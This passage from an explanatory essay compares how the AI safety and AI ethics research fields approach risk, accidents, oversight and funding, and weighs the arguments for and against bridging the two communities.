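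The two communities have not shown equal interest in this common ground. Among the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classed as bridging, 13 of 38 from AI safety discussed public oversight, including audits and incident reports, but only 1 of 21 from AI ethics did. Ethics researchers discussed it more often when attacking the other field, in 7 of 26 confrontational papers.

### Learning from real accidents

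Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, want safety researchers to start from failures that have already happened. Amodei and colleagues had used a cleaning robot to illustrate five problems, and Raji and Dobbe matched three of them with real cases.

To illustrate the problem of safe exploration, Raji and Dobbe chose two car crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber expected its software to make mistakes, so it had put an operator behind the wheel, but the operator was looking at a phone. Managers could check operators' behaviour afterwards but rarely did. Raji and Dobbe say investigators declared Uber's "inadequate safety culture" the official cause. This slightly overstates the finding, because the investigators put the operator's inattention first and the company's failings second. Still, the safeguard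 existed and people neglected it. In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on autopilot drove into a truck. Safety researchers had studied how to build machines that people can interrupt. This driver could have interrupted his, but he relied on the autopilot too much to do so.

The Netflix Prize illustrates side effects. Netflix released subscribers' film ratings for a contest to improve its recommendations, and Arvind Narayanan and a colleague showed how to identify people in the supposedly anonymous data. Subscribers sued, and Netflix cancelled a planned second contest. The cleaning robot broke the vase through an oversight, whereas Netflix gained from the data while its subscribers bore the risk. Raji and Dobbe doubt that Netflix would have backed down without a privacy law.

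Their example of scalable oversight is a system based on IBM's Watson and designed to advise doctors on cancer. A Texas hospital spent $62 million on it. Privacy law kept the developers from patients' records, so they trained it on guidelines and journal articles. No doctor ever trusted it enough to use it on a patient.

This method works best for failures that resemble earlier ones and offers little help with the unprecedented failures that theorists of superintelligence fear. It suits the agent break-outs of 2026 because an investigator can ask, as in the Uber case, who was supposed to be watching and whether they were.

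In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) responded to the *International AI Safety Report* from the standpoint of system safety, a branch of engineering that looks for the causes of accidents in organisations as well as machines. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind had proposed a similar approach to testing AI models, in which evaluators look at three levels: what a model produces, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. For a model that gives medical advice, evaluators might check whether it makes false claims about vaccines, whether users believe them, and whether fewer people get vaccinated. Most evaluators still stop at the first level, and Bo and colleagues find that published research involving human participants remains rare in both fields.

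Both sides distrust the usual tests. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a statement is true might only be detecting whether it contains a negation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the biggest opportunity for cooperation is working out together what tests can establish.

### One account of risk

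Some philosophers have tried to fit both sets of concerns into one theory. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could end or permanently cripple civilisation. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the catastrophe is abrupt; for example, a superintelligent machine takes over. On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a modest shock causes an irreversible collapse.

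Suppose fake videos have left voters unable to agree on who won an election, automated fraud has made people wary of banks, and surveillance has destroyed trust in the police. A cyberattack on the electricity grid then causes a week of blackouts. A healthy country would repair the grid and hold an inquiry, but here the earlier failures make the attack more damaging, because people may not believe the government's account of what happened and may start a run on the banks.

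If Kasirzadeh is right, many people in AI ethics already work on existential risk. But the hypothesis needs a threshold beyond which society cannot recover, and she leaves it to others to decide where to set it. Societies have also survived much misinformation and injustice. An ethics researcher might object that unfair treatment is wrong even if it never contributes to a catastrophe.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues made a similar argument within AI safety in 2025. They argued that as AI replaces people, people could gradually lose control of their economy, culture and governments without any sudden takeover. This has broadened some safety researchers' concerns, though mostly towards loss of control and less towards discrimination.

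*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) proposes assessing both kinds of risk with methods from corporate risk management. A chemical company can prepare both for a spill next week and for a market change that would ruin it in twenty years. Its managers place each risk on a grid by its likelihood and the damage it would do, then decide whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity. On the paper's trial grid, extinction is unlikely but has a very high impact, while bias is almost certain and has a lower impact.

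Sætra and Danaher call these placements hypothetical, but the two sides disagree about them. A grid that measures total damage also does not show who suffers it. Sætra and Danaher admit that some critics would regard the exercise as political, and they doubt that Gebru or Bender would fill in a grid with people they accuse of holding a sinister ideology. The two sides do not seem to have produced a joint grid since.

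### Changing the terms of the debate

In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published an editorial in Science called "AI safety on whose terms?". They accepted the word "safety" but argued that technologists should not decide alone which harms count or whose values an AI system should follow. They called for a "sociotechnical" approach that would include social scientists and the people AI affects.

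The term "sociotechnical AI safety" caught on, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say it remains unclear what it is in practice and how it differs from other safety work. They also suggest that calls for it may explain why some safety papers cover ethical concerns without engaging with ethics researchers' work on them.

Bristow and colleagues tried to discourage people from thinking in terms of two camps. They suggest being a "surprising validator", someone who says publicly when the other side is right, as Narayanan did when he said he had been wrong about distraction. Another suggestion is to test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi later did with their experiments on headlines. They also recommend separating the general concept of AI safety from particular versions of it, so that someone can reject longtermism and still want AI kept under control.

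In 2024 AIES, one of the main ethics conferences, published *Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, a summary of a longer paper. The full version shows how tense relations were. Bristow and colleagues withheld several references to protect individuals and thanked the people who had commented on their drafts without naming them.

### A joint association

Stuart Russell is president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which was founded in 2024. Its first conference, in Paris in February 2025, included Hinton, Bengio and Tegmark from the safety side and Kate Crawford and Margaret Mitchell from the ethics side. Mitchell had signed the reply to Tegmark's pause letter two years earlier. The association ended the conference by calling for global cooperation, binding safety standards and more public money for research, but the governments that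 met in Paris days later did not agree to any binding standards.

Bo and colleagues recruited most of the researchers in their study through the 2026 conference, which drew people from universities, companies, non-profits and government. They interviewed 17 of them about research that collects data directly from people, such as interviews or experiments. The interviewees liked having a joint venue but thought it still leaned towards safety. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year".

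Interviewees also described practical obstacles. One said a typical computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had lost the grant for a $300,000 study of how people work with AI. A theoretical researcher avoided studies with human participants for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research. In the accompanying survey, technical researchers reported collaborating across disciplines less than anyone else.

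The survey also found some agreement. Participants rated biased decisions and human extinction as the two most serious of the four risks, and technical, sociotechnical and governance researchers differed little over how serious each was. People at a joint conference are not typical of either field, but the result shows that a researcher can take both risks seriously.

A smaller network, Black in AI Safety and Ethics, supports Black people who want to work in either field. If more of them join AI safety, its researchers may pay more attention to race, which their papers rarely mention.

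### The case against bridging

Emily Bender objected in 2023 to calling the quarrel a "schism", because the word implies that a single community had split. She also said people who warn of existential risk are not "natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Bristow and colleagues believe that few people completely reject bridging the two sides, but they give no count.

A common worry is co-optation, in which one group mentions the other's concerns as cover without changing what it does. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging the two fields through shared research problems, associate this danger with coexistence, where the fields share venues but avoid their disagreements. A joint project that avoids the hard questions could carry the same risk. A company could add a page on fairness to a long safety document and claim to have dealt with both subjects. Bo and colleagues warn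 of "human-washing", in which researchers include a few human participants to make a weak study look well founded. Co-optation is a bigger danger when one side has more money, because that side can choose the venue and the agenda. A joint demand for a specific law is safer, because each side can check whether the text includes its own clause.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see a risk that a forced synthesis could dilute separate lines of research. In the warehouse example, the fairness researcher and the safety engineer found different faults because they were looking for different things. If they had shared one checklist, they might both have missed the same fault. This is not yet a serious worry because the fields are not close to merging, and so far few papers in either field engage with the other.

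The hardest objection to answer is that some goals conflict. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can run the model. Safety researchers worry that criminals will misuse it and that nobody can recall it. Ethics researchers worry that keeping models closed leaves a few companies in charge and shuts out people who cannot pay. A company can release a model in stages, but it must eventually publish the weights or withhold them. Other conflicts are mathematical. Badih Ghazi and colleagues proved that making a system both resistant to attack and protective of people's data is harder than achieving either alone.

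Funding creates a similar conflict. Suppose a foundation divides $10 million equally between auditing hiring software and preventing an AI takeover. Someone who thinks a takeover is practically impossible will consider $5 million wasted. Someone who puts the chance at 10% may think the foundation is spending far too little on preventing it. Both could be reasoning well from their beliefs, so an equal split is not neutral. Discussion might change their estimates, but until then the foundation has to decide whose to use.
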